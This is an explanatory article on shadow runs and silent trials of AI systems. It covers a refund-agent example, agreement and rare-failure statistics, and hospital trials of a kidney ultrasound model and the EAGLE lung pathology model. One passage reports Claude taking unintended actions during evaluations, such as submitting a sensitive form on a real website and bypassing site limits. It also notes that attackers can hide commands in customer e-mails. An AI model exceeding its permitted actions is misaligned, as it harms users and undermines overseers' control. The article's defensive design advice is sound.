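# Running AI agents in shadow mode alongside human staff: what it reveals that sandbox tests miss

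## What a shadow run is, how it is built and how it is scored

In a shadow run, an AI system processes live work in parallel with human staff, and its outputs are logged but nobody acts on them. Engineers also call this running a system "in shadow mode". The purpose is to see how the system handles real cases before it can affect any of them. In medicine, the practice is called a silent trial. A model makes predictions about current patients, but the clinicians treating them do not see the predictions.

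*The Integrator Advantage* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026), a position paper on agents in small and medium-sized companies, defines agentic AI as a system that can interpret a goal, break it into steps, find relevant knowledge, call tools, monitor intermediate results, and return or execute an outcome within set boundaries. This definition excludes chatbots that only answer questions.

A customer e-mails a shop to request a refund for a kettle that arrived with a cracked lid. A clerk reads the message, looks up the order, checks the returns policy, and then pays, refuses, asks for a photograph or passes the case to a supervisor. In a shadow run, an agent receives a copy of the e-mail, looks up the order, reads the policy and decides on, say, a full refund of £38. That decision goes into a log. The clerk never sees it, and the customer gets whatever the clerk decided.

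The data feed carries current records, images or messages to the agent, here the e-mail and the order record. An integration is a connection through which the agent reads from or writes to another system, such as the order database or the payment service. A write action is any step that changes something outside the agent, such as issuing the refund, replying to the customer or adding a note to the account. Escalation means that the agent hands a case to a person instead of completing it. Koch and Wellbrock's blueprint for a customer-request agent requires escalation for complaints, legal threats, price exceptions, special customers and requests about personal data, and whenever the agent's uncertainty passes a threshold.

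A shadow run falls between two other kinds of test, the sandbox pilot and the live pilot. A sandbox pilot uses prepared, historical or simulated data in an environment isolated from live work. The shop might give the agent two hundred old complaints and a dummy payment service. A live pilot is a limited deployment in which the agent's outputs reach real customers or staff. The agent might settle refunds under £20 by itself, or it might draft every reply for the clerk to approve. Although a person still decides in the second case, as in a shadow run, it is a live pilot because the clerk has read the agent's answer and may rely on it.

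When the agent gets a case wrong, the shop will want to know whether the cause was an infrastructure fault or a model error. An infrastructure fault is a failure in the data, tools, permissions, computing capacity or routing that the agent depends on. A model error is a wrong decision the model makes even though the information and tools it needed were available and working. If the agent refused a refund because the order database returned a blank delivery date, that is an infrastructure fault. If the date was there but the agent miscounted the thirty days, that is a model error. Sandbox pilots are fairly good at finding model errors like the miscount, but much worse at finding infrastructure faults like the blank date.

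### What a sandbox holds fixed

The builders of a sandbox can repeat one case a hundred times, test a type of fraud that the shop sees once a year, and let the agent make a terrible decision without real consequences. They get this control by holding constant conditions that would vary in live work.

Somebody exported or wrote the sandbox's order records for testing, and they tend to be complete. In the shop's real database, one customer may have two accounts, an old order may have lost its delivery date in a move between systems, and the warehouse may enter a returned kettle a day after it arrived. When the record shows no return, a clerk knows to ring the warehouse, but the agent has only the record to go on.

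Tools in a sandbox also respond promptly and in the expected format. Real tools time out and limit the number of calls per minute, their access tokens expire, and their field names change after updates. Some failures are hard to spot because they look like valid results. For example, an empty list of orders may mean that the customer bought nothing or that the search broke.

The test's designers also choose its cases. Even if they draw on last year's e-mails, they usually keep only the ones with a clear outcome, since nobody could score the others. Live requests arrive with two problems in one message, a photograph and no text, or a reference to yesterday's phone call. The mix of requests also changes when the shop holds a sale or a courier goes on strike.

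The last condition is the person who receives an escalation. In a sandbox pilot, a project team member plays the supervisor and answers within minutes. The real supervisor may have forty cases waiting on a Friday evening, or may have changed departments while the routing table still lists them in their old post.

A shadow run uses real records, tools and cases, but it reveals less about how escalation to a supervisor would work. Escalating a case is a write action, so the run logs the agent's decision to escalate without sending the case to a supervisor. As a result, nobody learns how long an answer would have taken.

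Weak survey evidence suggests that internal tests miss some failures that later reach customers. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports a survey of 140 respondents that the technology outlet VentureBeat ran in August 2026. Among those whose organisations evaluate systems before deployment, 61% reported at least one agent or language-model feature that passed internal testing and then caused a customer-facing failure within the previous twelve months. The respondents were readers and panel members who chose to take part. The figure also doesn't account for how many features each respondent's firm tested, so a firm with one failure among two hundred features counts the same as a firm where every feature failed. And "internal testing" could range from a dozen trial prompts to a full shadow run.

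In the same survey, willingness to rely on automated tests alone was lower in August than in July. In July, 75% of respondents at organisations with autonomous agents either allowed some production changes based on automated test results without human review or were building towards it. In August the share was 56%. Different people answered each month, and more of the August group had the final say on AI purchases, but Plumb notes that the share also fell among respondents with that authority, from 88% to 61%.

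### Building the run

To build a shadow run, engineers first add a branch to the organisation's incoming queue, so that each request goes to the clerk as before and a copy goes to the agent. Where they add the branch affects how closely the copies match what the agent will receive in service. Copies from the mail server include the broken attachments and odd character sets. Copies made overnight from the reporting database have already been cleaned up, which the agent's live requests will not be. The overnight copies are easier to arrange, but a run that uses them is closer to a sandbox pilot than the name "shadow run" suggests.

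The copy should also contain all the information the clerk gets. If the clerk can phone the customer and the agent has only the email, they will sometimes disagree because the clerk learned something on the call.

Next, the agent needs read access to orders, customer history and policy documents. Koch and Wellbrock advise against running a production agent through a shared service account or permanently under an employee's login. They want it to have its own identity, the narrowest permissions that the task allows, and credentials that can be revoked. In a shadow run, a separate identity also makes it possible to tell from the database's logs which look-ups came from the agent. Reading can have side effects. Opening a message may mark it as read, and the clerk may then overlook it. A look-up may lock a record that the clerk is trying to edit, and several thousand extra queries a day may slow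 the system for everybody. Engineers should look for these side effects before the run begins, because some apparent reads will turn out to be write actions.

To stop the agent from making real changes, the usual design puts a small program, called a gateway, between the agent and its tools. The gateway lets requests for information through and blocks any request to change something. When the agent calls the refund tool for £38, the gateway records the order number, the amount and the time, but sends nothing to the payment service. A sensible default is to block every tool that nobody has yet classified.

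The gateway must still reply to the agent, or the agent will treat the refund as failed and try again. The reply is typically an invented confirmation, so the agent's later steps rest partly on false information. The real payment service might have rejected the customer's expired card, and the run will never show it. A shadow run therefore tests how an integration reads data far better than how it writes data.

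Telling the agent in its instructions that this is only a test and that it must not issue refunds is a poor substitute for a gateway. The model processes that instruction alongside other text, including the customer's e-mail, in which an attacker can hide commands (prompt injection). Even without an attacker, the model may misjudge which tools change something. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists cases in which the company's AI model, Claude, took actions that staff had not intended, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations, an external control that works whatever the model decides.

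The shop's equivalent is to keep the payment credentials where the agent cannot reach them and to give the agent's account no write permission in the target systems. Then a mistake in the gateway alone would not send money out.

The agent's output must also stay hidden from staff, at least until they have closed the case and preferably for the whole run. A clerk who has seen "refund £38" on the screen is more likely to pay £38, which raises the agreement between the two without making the agent any more accurate. Leaks usually happen in ordinary ways, such as when the agent's drafts land in a shared mailbox folder or a manager puts the results on a wall display. If supervisors later judge the disputed cases, the answers they receive should not show the agent's name.

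For each case, the log should record the input exactly as it arrived, every tool call with its full reply (including errors and empty results), the actions the agent proposed, and the clerk's decision. It should also record the versions of the model, instructions, tools and policy documents. If a supplier updates the model halfway through the run, the run contains two agents whose results need separate scores.

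Times should be recorded just as carefully. Suppose the clerk pays a refund at 10:02 and the agent, delayed in a queue, opens the account at 10:05. The agent then sees the clerk's answer on the record before making its own decision. Unless both times are recorded, the case looks like an ordinary agreement or disagreement. Recorded inputs and replies also allow replay, which means running a recorded case again with one thing changed to see whether the outcome changes.

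### When the agent and the staff take different paths

An e-mail that needs one decision is easy to shadow, but much casework takes several steps. The main technical difficulty in shadowing such work is state divergence. Once staff act differently from the agent, the case continues from what the staff did, and the agent's later steps no longer follow from its own plan.

Suppose the agent would ask the customer for a photograph of the lid, but the clerk, who has seen six cracked lids that week, refunds the money at once. The customer says thank you and the case closes. Nobody can know whether the customer would have sent the photograph, and the agent never reaches the second step of its plan.

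One way to continue the run is for engineers to reset the agent at every step, replacing its version of the case with what happened under the staff and then asking for its next decision. Every input stays real, and each of the agent's decisions can be compared with a staff decision. Language models are normally trained in a similar way, predicting each next word from the true preceding text and not from their own earlier guesses.

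The drawback is that the clerk repairs the agent's mistakes as they occur. If an agent takes the right step 95% of the time and is reset after each step, it scores about 95% on a ten-step case. Working alone, it would get through all ten steps in only 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of cases, assuming its errors were independent and it could undo none of them. The real figure could be higher, because agents sometimes notice a mistake and recover, or lower, because an early misreading of the order may make every later step wrong. You can't tell from the reset score whether it is higher or lower. A smaller problem is leakage, since a clerk's note that reads "known fault, refunded" gives the agent a strong hint about what to do next.

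The other way is to let the agent continue its own plan in simulation. A second language model plays the customer, and a copy of the order database accepts the agent's changes. This shows the whole plan, including how an early error affects later steps. But the simulated customer may find the photograph straight away, where a real one would send a blurred video, lose patience or never reply. Everything after the fork is therefore sandbox evidence again. The clerk also never faced that situation, so a reviewer (a person or model that grades the agent's recorded decisions) has to judge the result without a staff decision to compare it with.

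The reset is better for checking data feeds and read access, since it keeps the agent on real records until the case closes. The simulation more directly tests whether the agent could finish a case unaided, but its evidence is weaker. The same log can support both, provided that the two sets of results are kept separate. The report should also state how often the paths split and at which step, because the choice of method hardly matters if nine cases in ten never split, but affects most of the later scores if half of them split at the second step.

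### Agreement, chance and rare failures

To score the agent's decisions, the shop needs a reference answer to compare each one with. In a shadow run, this is often what the staff member did, which is easy to obtain but sometimes wrong.

The comparison is paired because the clerk and the agent decide the same requests, so a difference in refunds can't come from a difference in the requests. If the clerk took Monday's e-mails and the agent took Tuesday's, the difference might come from a bad batch of kettles on Tuesday. The following figures are invented and describe a run of 1,000 requests with only two possible decisions.

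| | Agent refunds | Agent refuses | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Clerk refunds** | 870 | 30 | 900 |
| **Clerk refuses** | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| **Total** | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

The agreement rate is the share of cases in which the two decisions match. Here it is 870 plus 50 out of 1,000, or 92%. An agent that refunded every request without reading it would score nearly as high, agreeing with this clerk 90% of the time.

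Cohen's kappa, a statistic that takes its name from the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, A, with the agreement E that two deciders would reach by chance if each kept its own overall rates of refunding and refusing:

κ = (A − E) / (1 − E)

The clerk refunds 90% of requests and the agent 92%. By chance alone, both would refund in 0.90 × 0.92 = 82.8% of cases, and both would refuse in 0.10 × 0.08 = 0.8%. So E is 83.6%, and kappa is (0.92 − 0.836) / (1 − 0.836), or about 0.51. The agent achieved about half of the possible agreement beyond chance. For the agent that always refunds, A and E are both 90%, so kappa is zero.

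A good kappa is hard to define in the abstract. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents already in use, reports a kappa of 0.636 for human annotators who sorted survey answers into application domains. That is well short of 1 for a fairly ordinary labelling job. An agent that scores 0.6 against one clerk may therefore be doing about as well as a second clerk would. The shop can check by giving a sample of the requests to a second clerk and calculating kappa between the two clerks.

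Kappa gives the same weight to both kinds of disagreement, although the 50 refunds that the clerk would have refused lose the shop money and the 30 refusals lose it customers. It also depends on how common each decision is, so a value from the January returns season is not directly comparable with one from June. Publishing the whole table avoids most of these problems.

When only two decisions are possible and one of them is right, pairing lets a supervisor measure the difference in accuracy between clerk and agent by reviewing only the 80 disagreements. In each of the 920 agreements, the two are right or wrong together, so these cases cannot affect the difference. Suppose the supervisor sides with the clerk in 52 disagreements and with the agent in 28. The clerk is then more accurate by 24 cases in 1,000, or 2.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.7 to 4.1 points. The agreements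 still matter for measuring how accurate each one is, because the disagreements won't reveal errors that both make, such as misreading the returns policy in the same way.

None of these measures says much about rare failures, and a rare failure may be what the shop fears most: a refund of £3,800 on a £38 kettle. Suppose that the run contains none. If the true failure rate is p and the n cases are independent, the probability of seeing no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that probability drops to 5%:

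(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. After 300 clean cases, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. In a shop with 50,000 requests a year, that rate would mean 500 such payments a year. Lowering the bound to one in ten thousand would require 30,000 clean cases.

Even this bound is too low for many runs. Forty e-mails about the same faulty batch should count as closer to one case than to forty. If only 12 of the 300 requests came from business accounts, which follow different rules, the bound for those accounts is about 22%. The formula is also valid only if reviewers notice every failure. If they catch only half, the bound doubles.

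The limit here is time, particularly for a small organisation. Koch and Wellbrock set out a 90-day plan for a company's first agent, with days 46 to 70 for the prototype and shadow mode. Even if the prototype were ready on the first of those 25 days, a firm with 20 requests per working day would collect only about 360 cases. If none of them failed, the upper bound on the failure rate would be a little over 0.8%. That much evidence can expose a broken feed, which tends to affect case after case, but it is weak support for letting the agent pay out money unsupervised.

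### How organisations evaluate agents at present

The best figures on current practice come from Pan and colleagues, whose study ran from April to November 2025. They interviewed 20 teams that had an agent in production or in a pilot with real users. They also collected 306 survey responses from people who build agents, and kept the 86 from people whose systems were in production or pilot use. Every survey question was optional, so the number of answers behind each percentage varies widely.

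Of the 31 people who answered the question on evaluation, 74% reported human-in-the-loop methods, in which experts, operators or users check the outputs. Respondents could choose more than one method, and 52% used a language model as a judge while 42% used fixed rules. The paper's abstract states that 74% "depend primarily on human evaluation", but the answers show only that human checking was the most common method, not that respondents relied on it most.

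Most of that checking differs from a shadow run because the people doing it see the agent's output. In the interviews, agents in production typically suggested an action and an expert approved it. One team's agent writes bug reports for engineers to review and cannot modify production systems. This restriction blocks write actions much as a gateway does, but because the engineers read the reports, their approvals show only whether they found them acceptable, not what they would have concluded on their own.

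A shadow run would supply a baseline that many of these teams lack. Only 39% of respondents compared their agent with a non-agentic alternative, such as existing software or people doing the task, and 26% said that no meaningful baseline existed. Among the 20 interviewed teams, 15 worked without a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with known answers. They relied on user feedback, production monitoring and A/B tests, which give different versions to different users, so real users did a fair part of the testing. Some of the trouble also seems to come from the systems around the model. Five of the interviewed teams said that older systems, with their security and compliance requirements, limited what the agent could do or where they could deploy it.

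In the paper's figures on autonomy, 68% of 60 respondents said their agent runs for at most ten steps before a person intervenes ("fewer than 10" in some parts of the paper), and 47% said fewer than five. Shorter runs leave less room for the agent's path to diverge from the staff's, so a step-by-step reset distorts the result less. With a 95% success rate per step and the same crude assumptions as before, an agent gets four steps in a row right about 81% of the time, compared with 60% for ten.

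Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the teams they interviewed were mostly in the Americas and that their survey respondents probably came disproportionately from the researchers' own professional networks. They present the results more as qualitative evidence about practice than as fixed rates. Their data collection ended in November 2025, and step limits could have changed since.

Koch and Wellbrock call shadow mode the most important discipline in their plan. They write that it reveals missing data, classes of hallucination (recurring types of plausible but unsupported output), fragile integrations, false escalations, prompt injection problems and hidden correction work by employees. This list is advice, since their paper synthesises existing literature and reports no new field study. They say the framework needs validation through case studies or interviews.

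Their version of shadow mode is also looser than the usual one, since it allows "real or realistic cases". A run on realistic cases alone is a sandbox pilot, and could hardly reveal missing data in a feed it didn't use.

Some items on the list follow almost directly from the design. If the agent reads live records through the connections it will use in service, gaps in the records and broken connections will appear in the log, though someone has to check it to find them. False escalations will appear as cases the agent would have handed over but the clerk closed without difficulty. A shadow run is less reliable for detecting prompt injection, because it includes only the attacks that happen to arrive during the run. By the 3/n rule, a month without an incident proves little, so deliberate attacks in a sandbox are the better test.

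Hidden correction work is the hardest item to accept, because in a strict shadow run the staff never see the agent's drafts and have nothing to correct. Reviewers could estimate the work by timing how long they need to repair a draft, but the real burden would appear only in a live pilot, such as the production test with human approval that Koch and Wellbrock schedule for days 71 to 85. Their plan also has the company measure trust during the shadow phase. That would be difficult unless employees could see the agent's answers, and once they can, their own decisions are no longer an independent reference.

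## A kidney ultrasound model that failed because of an image format

Between August and December 2020, a research team at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children (SickKids) ran a silent trial of a model that predicts from ultrasound images whether an infant's kidney will need surgery. The model had done well on the hospital's older images. On new patients it flagged every kidney, mostly because the new images were in a different file format. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) reports the result of each step in the search for the cause, including the steps that didn't help.

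The system was a predictive model, not an agent. It took in two images and returned a probability, and it couldn't call tools or escalate to a person. The trial is also six years old and doesn't show what current models can do. It is relevant here because an agent's data feed can break in the same way.

Hydronephrosis is a swelling of one or both kidneys caused by urine not draining properly. More than 80% of children who have it before birth never need surgery, according to Khondker, Hua and colleagues (2025) in *Longitudinal image-based prediction of surgical intervention in infants with hydronephrosis*. Doctors can't easily tell early on which children will need it, so infants come back for an ultrasound every three to six months, typically for several years. Some also have a diuretic renogram, a nuclear scan that involves a radioactive tracer, a needle in a vein and a catheter. The team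 hoped that a model could identify low-risk infants from an early ultrasound and spare many of them the renogram.

During the trial, the clinic treated its patients as usual. A separate research team ran the model on the images from each visit and recorded its predictions, which the clinicians did not see. To check the predictions, the researchers later looked up which children had had surgery. They counted a kidney as obstructed if a surgeon had operated to relieve an obstruction.

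### Every kidney flagged

Sensitivity is the share of obstructed kidneys that the model flags, and specificity is the share of non-obstructed kidneys that it clears. Both depend on the threshold, the probability above which the model flags a kidney. Lowering it leads to fewer missed obstructions but more false alarms. The team chose a threshold aiming for 90% sensitivity in its validation data, because a missed obstruction would be particularly harmful.

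The third measure, AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen obstructed kidney a higher score than a randomly chosen non-obstructed one, with a tie counting as half. A perfect model has an AUROC of 1.0, and guessing gives 0.5.

The original data set held 1,643 kidneys from 294 patients, because the paper counts a kidney again each time the child has another scan. Of these, 187 were obstructed. On a random fifth of this set, the model had an AUROC of 0.90, a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 69%.

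The first silent set had 523 kidneys from 150 patients. AUROC fell to 0.50, sensitivity rose to 100% and specificity dropped to 0%. The model flagged all 136 obstructed kidneys and all 387 others. It would have looked perfect to anyone who checked only sensitivity, but in service it would have given doctors no reason to spare any infant a test.

Kwong and colleagues give a 95% interval of 0.50 to 0.50 for that AUROC. A model that scored this many kidneys at random would have an interval of roughly 0.44 to 0.56. An interval with no width suggests that the model gave practically the same score to every image.

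A failure this complete is visible long before surgical outcomes come in. If most infants with the condition never need an operation, a few dozen flagged kidneys in a row should look suspicious. The paper doesn't say when the team noticed. It also mentions no warning from the software, which returned a probability for each kidney as usual.

Earlier tests had missed the problem. The random fifth came from the same files as the training images, so it shared their format. *Predicting Obstructive Hydronephrosis Based on Ultrasound Alone* (Erdman, Skreta and colleagues, 2020) had also reported an AUROC of 0.93 on a "prospective" test set of 89 patients. A later paper from the group, *From Single-Visit to Multi-Visit Image-Based Models* (Hua, Rickard and colleagues, 2022), indicates that the 2020 study had split its patients by time. The 89 were therefore probably the most recent patients in a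 single collection, whose images had all been prepared the same way. Such a test can't show how a model will handle files that arrive by a new route.

### The search for the cause

The team suspected three causes. The children in the silent set were younger, averaging 35 weeks old compared with 61 in the old set. Right kidneys made up 42% of the obstructed kidneys, up from 36%, though left kidneys were still the majority and the paper is wrong to call the new group predominantly right-sided. The new images also looked different from the old ones, even after the same cropping and contrast adjustment.

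Kwong and colleagues tested these one after another. Every test on the first silent set used models trained only on the original data.

| Test | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Random fifth of the original set, images only | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| First silent set, images only | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| First silent set, age and side added | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| The same, with age set to zero | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.005 |
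| The same, with side set to zero | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.005 |
| First silent set saved as JPEG, age and side added | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.32 |
| First silent set saved as JPEG, images only | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.26 |
| Second silent set after retraining, age and side added | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.54 |
| Second silent set after retraining, images only | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.52 |

They gave the model each child's age and the side of the kidney as extra inputs so that it could adjust for the shift. That raised AUROC by 0.01. They then removed each input in turn by setting all its values to zero. The paper calls the gains small but significant, which is fair for AUROC, but the specificity gain of 0.005 amounts to about two kidneys out of 387.

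Next they looked at the files. The original images were processed JPEGs, while the new ones were PNGs, some processed and some not. Passing the PNGs through the usual preparation steps didn't help. The team then saved the prepared images as JPEGs and read them back in before giving them to the model. AUROC rose to 0.84 for the image-only model and 0.85 for the version with age and side.

This replay is strong evidence that the main fault was in the data path. The two image-only tests on the first silent set used the same training data and the same patients, so the children's ages and the sides of their obstructed kidneys were identical in both. The extra save recovered 0.34 of the 0.40 that AUROC had lost. Once the files were right, age and side added only 0.01, well within the margin of error.

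It is less clear why the extra save fixed the problem. JPEG discards some detail to make files smaller, and PNG does not, but lost detail alone seems a weak explanation for a total collapse. *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017) tested image classifiers on both formats and found that the choice hardly mattered except for very low-contrast pictures. Saving an image as JPEG also normally reduces each pixel to whole numbers from 0 to 255 and drops any transparency layer, whereas a PNG can hold a wider range of values and keep that layer. If the new images reached the model on a different numerical scale, that could explain why it gave every image nearly the same score. Kwong and colleagues identified the faulty step but do not report a test that would separate these possible explanations.

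This failure is better described as an infrastructure fault than a model error. The images reached the model in a different format from the one it was trained on, and changing the files fixed most of the problem without changing the model. You could still argue that it was a model error, since a more robust model might have handled either format.

### The false alarms that remained

After the fix, the image-only model still correctly identified only about 100 of the 387 non-obstructed kidneys. At the specificity it had on the older images, it would have identified about 267.

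The threshold may account for much of this gap. It was meant to give 90% sensitivity but gave 99% on the new images, which suggests that scores on those images were generally higher, for healthy and obstructed kidneys alike. AUROC can't detect such a shift because it depends only on the order of the scores, which stays the same when every score rises by the same amount. Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023) warn in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* that a new scanner or an update to image-processing software can change how a model performs in the clinic even when its AUROC holds up. *Application of a validated prostate MRI deep learning system* gives an idea of the size of the effect. Thresholds that gave at least 90% sensitivity on one data set gave between 74% and 97% on others, with specificity between 37% and 76%.

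Applying a new threshold to the same scores would have tested this explanation for the kidney model, but Kwong and colleagues do not report trying one. A change in the mix of ultrasound machines could also have caused the drop. Philips machines produced 60% of the original scans but 23% of the first silent set, while Toshiba's share rose from 31% to 53%. The team did not test the effect of this change separately.

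Instead it retrained the model on the original and first silent sets together, then tested it on a second silent set of 711 kidneys from 202 patients. AUROC was 0.91 with age and side and 0.92 without them, so the extra inputs did not improve it. Specificity rose to between 0.52 and 0.54, but the patients and the training data had both changed, so it is impossible to tell how much of that improvement came from retraining.

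In round numbers, the image-only model caught 74 of the 75 obstructed kidneys and raised about 305 false alarms, so roughly one flag in five was correct. That may be acceptable for a tool meant to rule out surgery, but it would be a poor basis for recommending an operation.

The team also checked the second set by sex, side, ultrasound machine and postal code. Sensitivity was at least 95% in every group that had any obstructed kidneys. The paper says that specificity was above 50% throughout, but its table gives 48% for children with swelling on the left side only. Some of the groups are tiny. The 100% sensitivity for girls is based on six obstructed kidneys, so the true miss rate could still be as high as 39%, although the paper prints an interval of 1.00 to 1.00 for the sensitivity.

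### What families and staff said

While running the hidden predictions, the team also gave families a questionnaire after clinic visits. Of 44 respondents, 34 said the most important thing to know was whether their child would need surgery, which the model tries to predict. Sixty-eight percent supported using AI in their care. Those who opposed it worried that it would replace contact with the doctor, or felt they knew too little about AI. The questionnaire was home-made and unvalidated, and the sample was small, but the team learned from the answers what it would have to explain before a clinical trial. In team meetings, clinicians said they expected the tool to help them identify children at risk of surgery without adding much time to a visit.

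### The reference answer and the blinding

Surgery is a convenient reference answer because it appears in the hospital's records, but the decision to operate also depends on the surgeon's judgement, the family's wishes and the guidelines of the day. Khondker and colleagues compared patient groups from three hospitals and found surgery rates of 12%, 5% and 67%, which they attributed partly to possible differences in who gets an operation. In a related study, *The hydronephrosis severity index* (Erdman, Rickard and colleagues, 2022), the group checked its obstructed cases against what surgeons found during the operation. No such check exists for children who never had surgery. A child who had surgery after the researchers collected the outcomes would count as non-obstructed, so a correct flag would be recorded as a false alarm.

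Kwong and colleagues treated repeat scans of the same child as independent, so their intervals are probably too narrow. The first silent set averages about three and a half kidney images per patient. The 0.90 on the original data may also be too high, because the paper describes the test portion as a random fifth and does not say whether all of one child's scans stayed on the same side of the split.

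The blinding was also incomplete. Mandy Rickard, a nurse practitioner who leads the hydronephrosis clinic, also oversaw the model and is an author of the trial paper. *Exposure to AI models may improve clinical efficiency and care*, SickKids' own account, says that she learned to anticipate the model's output during its silent phase. Over three years, the share of children she sent for nuclear scans fell from 80% to 58%. The hospital attributes the fall to her exposure to the model, though other causes are hard to rule out with one clinician and no comparison group. If the hospital is right, the model affected care without anyone showing her a prediction for the patient in front of her. The simplest precaution is to keep the people who run the model separate from those who make the decisions, which is difficult in a small specialist clinic.

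### Images moved by hand

The silent trial took place at one hospital. Erdman, Rickard and colleagues (2024), in *The Hydronephrosis Severity Index guides paediatric antenatal hydronephrosis management*, later tested a version of the model on patients from three other hospitals and found AUROCs of at least 0.90, sensitivities of at least 80% and specificities above 50%. This is good evidence that the model works on other hospitals' patients, but much weaker evidence that it works with their data feeds, because in the work that Hua and colleagues describe, two of those hospitals sent their images to SickKids, where the researchers prepared them.

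Even at SickKids, the trial did not test an automatic connection to the hospital's systems. The research team recorded the predictions, and its application requires a user to choose and upload two image files, which took less than a minute and is fast enough for a clinic visit. An automatic connection would have to select the right images, convert them and send them to the model without help, and each new conversion could bring back the kind of fault that the JPEG step fixed. In October 2024, *AI Tool Transforms Hydronephrosis Diagnosis*, from Cincinnati Children's, still listed automatic image selection and integration into imaging software as plans.

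Clinicians will still upload images manually in the next test that SickKids planned. Syfrah (2026), a clinical trial listing, describes a study of 322 children planned to start in August 2026. A clinician will write a care plan, upload the ultrasound images, see the model's prediction and decide whether to revise the plan. A second clinician, who does not know whether the plan changed, will make the final decision. This is a live pilot because the first clinician sees the model's prediction.

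## Silent trials inside hospital pathology systems

In the kidney trial, a person had to choose and upload the images. A pathology team at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center (MSK) in New York automated that step for a lung cancer model called EAGLE. Software found each new patient's slide and ran the model, so the trial tested the data feed as well as the model. The software stored each prediction, and the treating doctors did not see it.

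EAGLE (EGFR AI Genomic Lung Evaluation) is a predictive model, not an agent. It uses an image of a tissue slide to estimate the probability that a lung adenocarcinoma, the most common type of lung cancer, has a mutation in the EGFR gene. Patients with the mutation benefit from drugs that target it, so doctors usually wait to find out whether it is present before choosing a first treatment.

Sequencing the tumour's DNA gives that answer in two to three weeks. MSK also runs a rapid test that takes about two days, but it misses some rarer mutations and uses up part of a very small biopsy. According to *Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model* (Campanella, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), up to a quarter of cases then have too little tissue left for sequencing. EAGLE needs only the stained slide that the laboratory already makes for diagnosis. The plan is to skip the rapid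 test whenever the model is nearly certain and use the saved tissue for sequencing.

### Four months of hidden predictions

The team further trained Prov-GigaPath, a public model trained on a large collection of pathology slides, on 5,174 slides from MSK. EAGLE divides a slide into small patches, converts each patch into a list of numbers, gives more weight to the informative patches and combines them into one probability.

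The silent trial ran from May to August 2024. Every hour, one program looked for newly scanned slides and another looked for lung cancer cases sent for molecular testing. When a slide matched a case, the system copied it to a computer with a graphics processor and immediately ran the model. If a case had several slides, the system used the one scanned first. It also recorded when the laboratory registered the rapid test and when each result arrived.

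EAGLE's prediction was ready a median of 44 minutes after registration, compared with 49 hours for the rapid test and 18 days for sequencing. The model takes about 68 seconds per slide. Most of the 44 minutes was probably spent copying the file and waiting for the next hourly check, a wait that would average half an hour. The laboratory had usually scanned the slide several days before, so running the model straight after scanning would give an even earlier answer.

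EAGLE performed about as well in the silent trial as it had on comparable earlier samples, which is a good outcome. The silent analysis covered only samples from the original tumour site and gave an AUROC of 0.890. For those primary samples, AUROC had been 0.90 on older MSK slides and 0.896 in a rehearsal set that the team used to choose its thresholds. The published figure for all 1,742 older MSK slides is lower, at 0.847, but it includes metastases (tumours that have spread to other organs), on which EAGLE is much weaker, so the difference doesn't show that the model improved in live use. AUROC on slides from other institutions was 0.870. That figure is based on fewer slides than the stated 1,484, because the total counts many slides from the Mount Sinai hospitals two or three times, once for each scanner.

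The team used two thresholds to decide who could skip the rapid test. At the strictest setting, a score below 0.004 counted as negative and a score above 0.999 as positive, and everyone in between would have the rapid test. This would have avoided 25% of rapid tests in the rehearsal set but only 18% in the silent trial. The loosest setting, with thresholds of 0.038 and 0.995, would have avoided 43% in both.

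These savings are calculated, because all the patients in the trial were due to have the rapid test anyway. *High Time for Pathology AI* (2026) points out that a silent deployment can't directly establish that pathologists' workload or reporting time would fall. The safety margin is also uncertain. At the loosest setting, 96.3% of the combined workflow's negative results were correct, compared with 95.4% for the rapid test alone in 1,685 earlier patients. Campanella and colleagues conclude that the workflow is no worse than the rapid test, but the 95% interval runs from 93.0% to 99.2%, so it could be slightly worse.

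Thresholds this close to 0 and 1 may not transfer well to another hospital. The team scanned 224 Mount Sinai slides on three makes of scanner. Scores from the Philips and Aperio scanners had a correlation of 0.83, although AUROC was nearly the same for both. The team takes this as a sign of robustness, but the same slide could fall on different sides of a 0.004 cut-off depending on the scanner. MSK's silent trial used only Aperio scanners.

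Some of the errors had a biological explanation. When EAGLE gave a high score to a tumour without an EGFR mutation, sequencing had found a change in a related gene, such as ERBB2 or MET. The trial had too few missed mutations to show a pattern, so the team also looked at low-scoring EGFR-positive cases more generally. These included samples that were mostly blood, loose cells without tissue structure, and tumours that looked unusual for this mutation.

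### Cases that dropped out

Campanella and colleagues do not report how many cases the pipeline missed or failed to process. It processed 315 cases over four months, while MSK handles 90 to 110 lung cancer cases a month that need EGFR testing, or 360 to 440 over the same length of time. MSK's figure covers several types of lung cancer, but the trial took only adenocarcinomas with a rapid test on order, so the difference between the two totals does not show how many cases were lost.

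Of the 315 slides, 197 were primary samples, and the analysis appears to include a sequencing result for all of them. That is surprising if up to a quarter of cases normally have too little tissue to sequence. Cases without a sequencing result were most likely left out before the team counted the 315. If so, the trial provides the least evidence about the smallest biopsies, where saving tissue would help most and where EAGLE tends to be less accurate. The rehearsal set has a similar gap, with 397 primary samples in the methods and 374 in the results.

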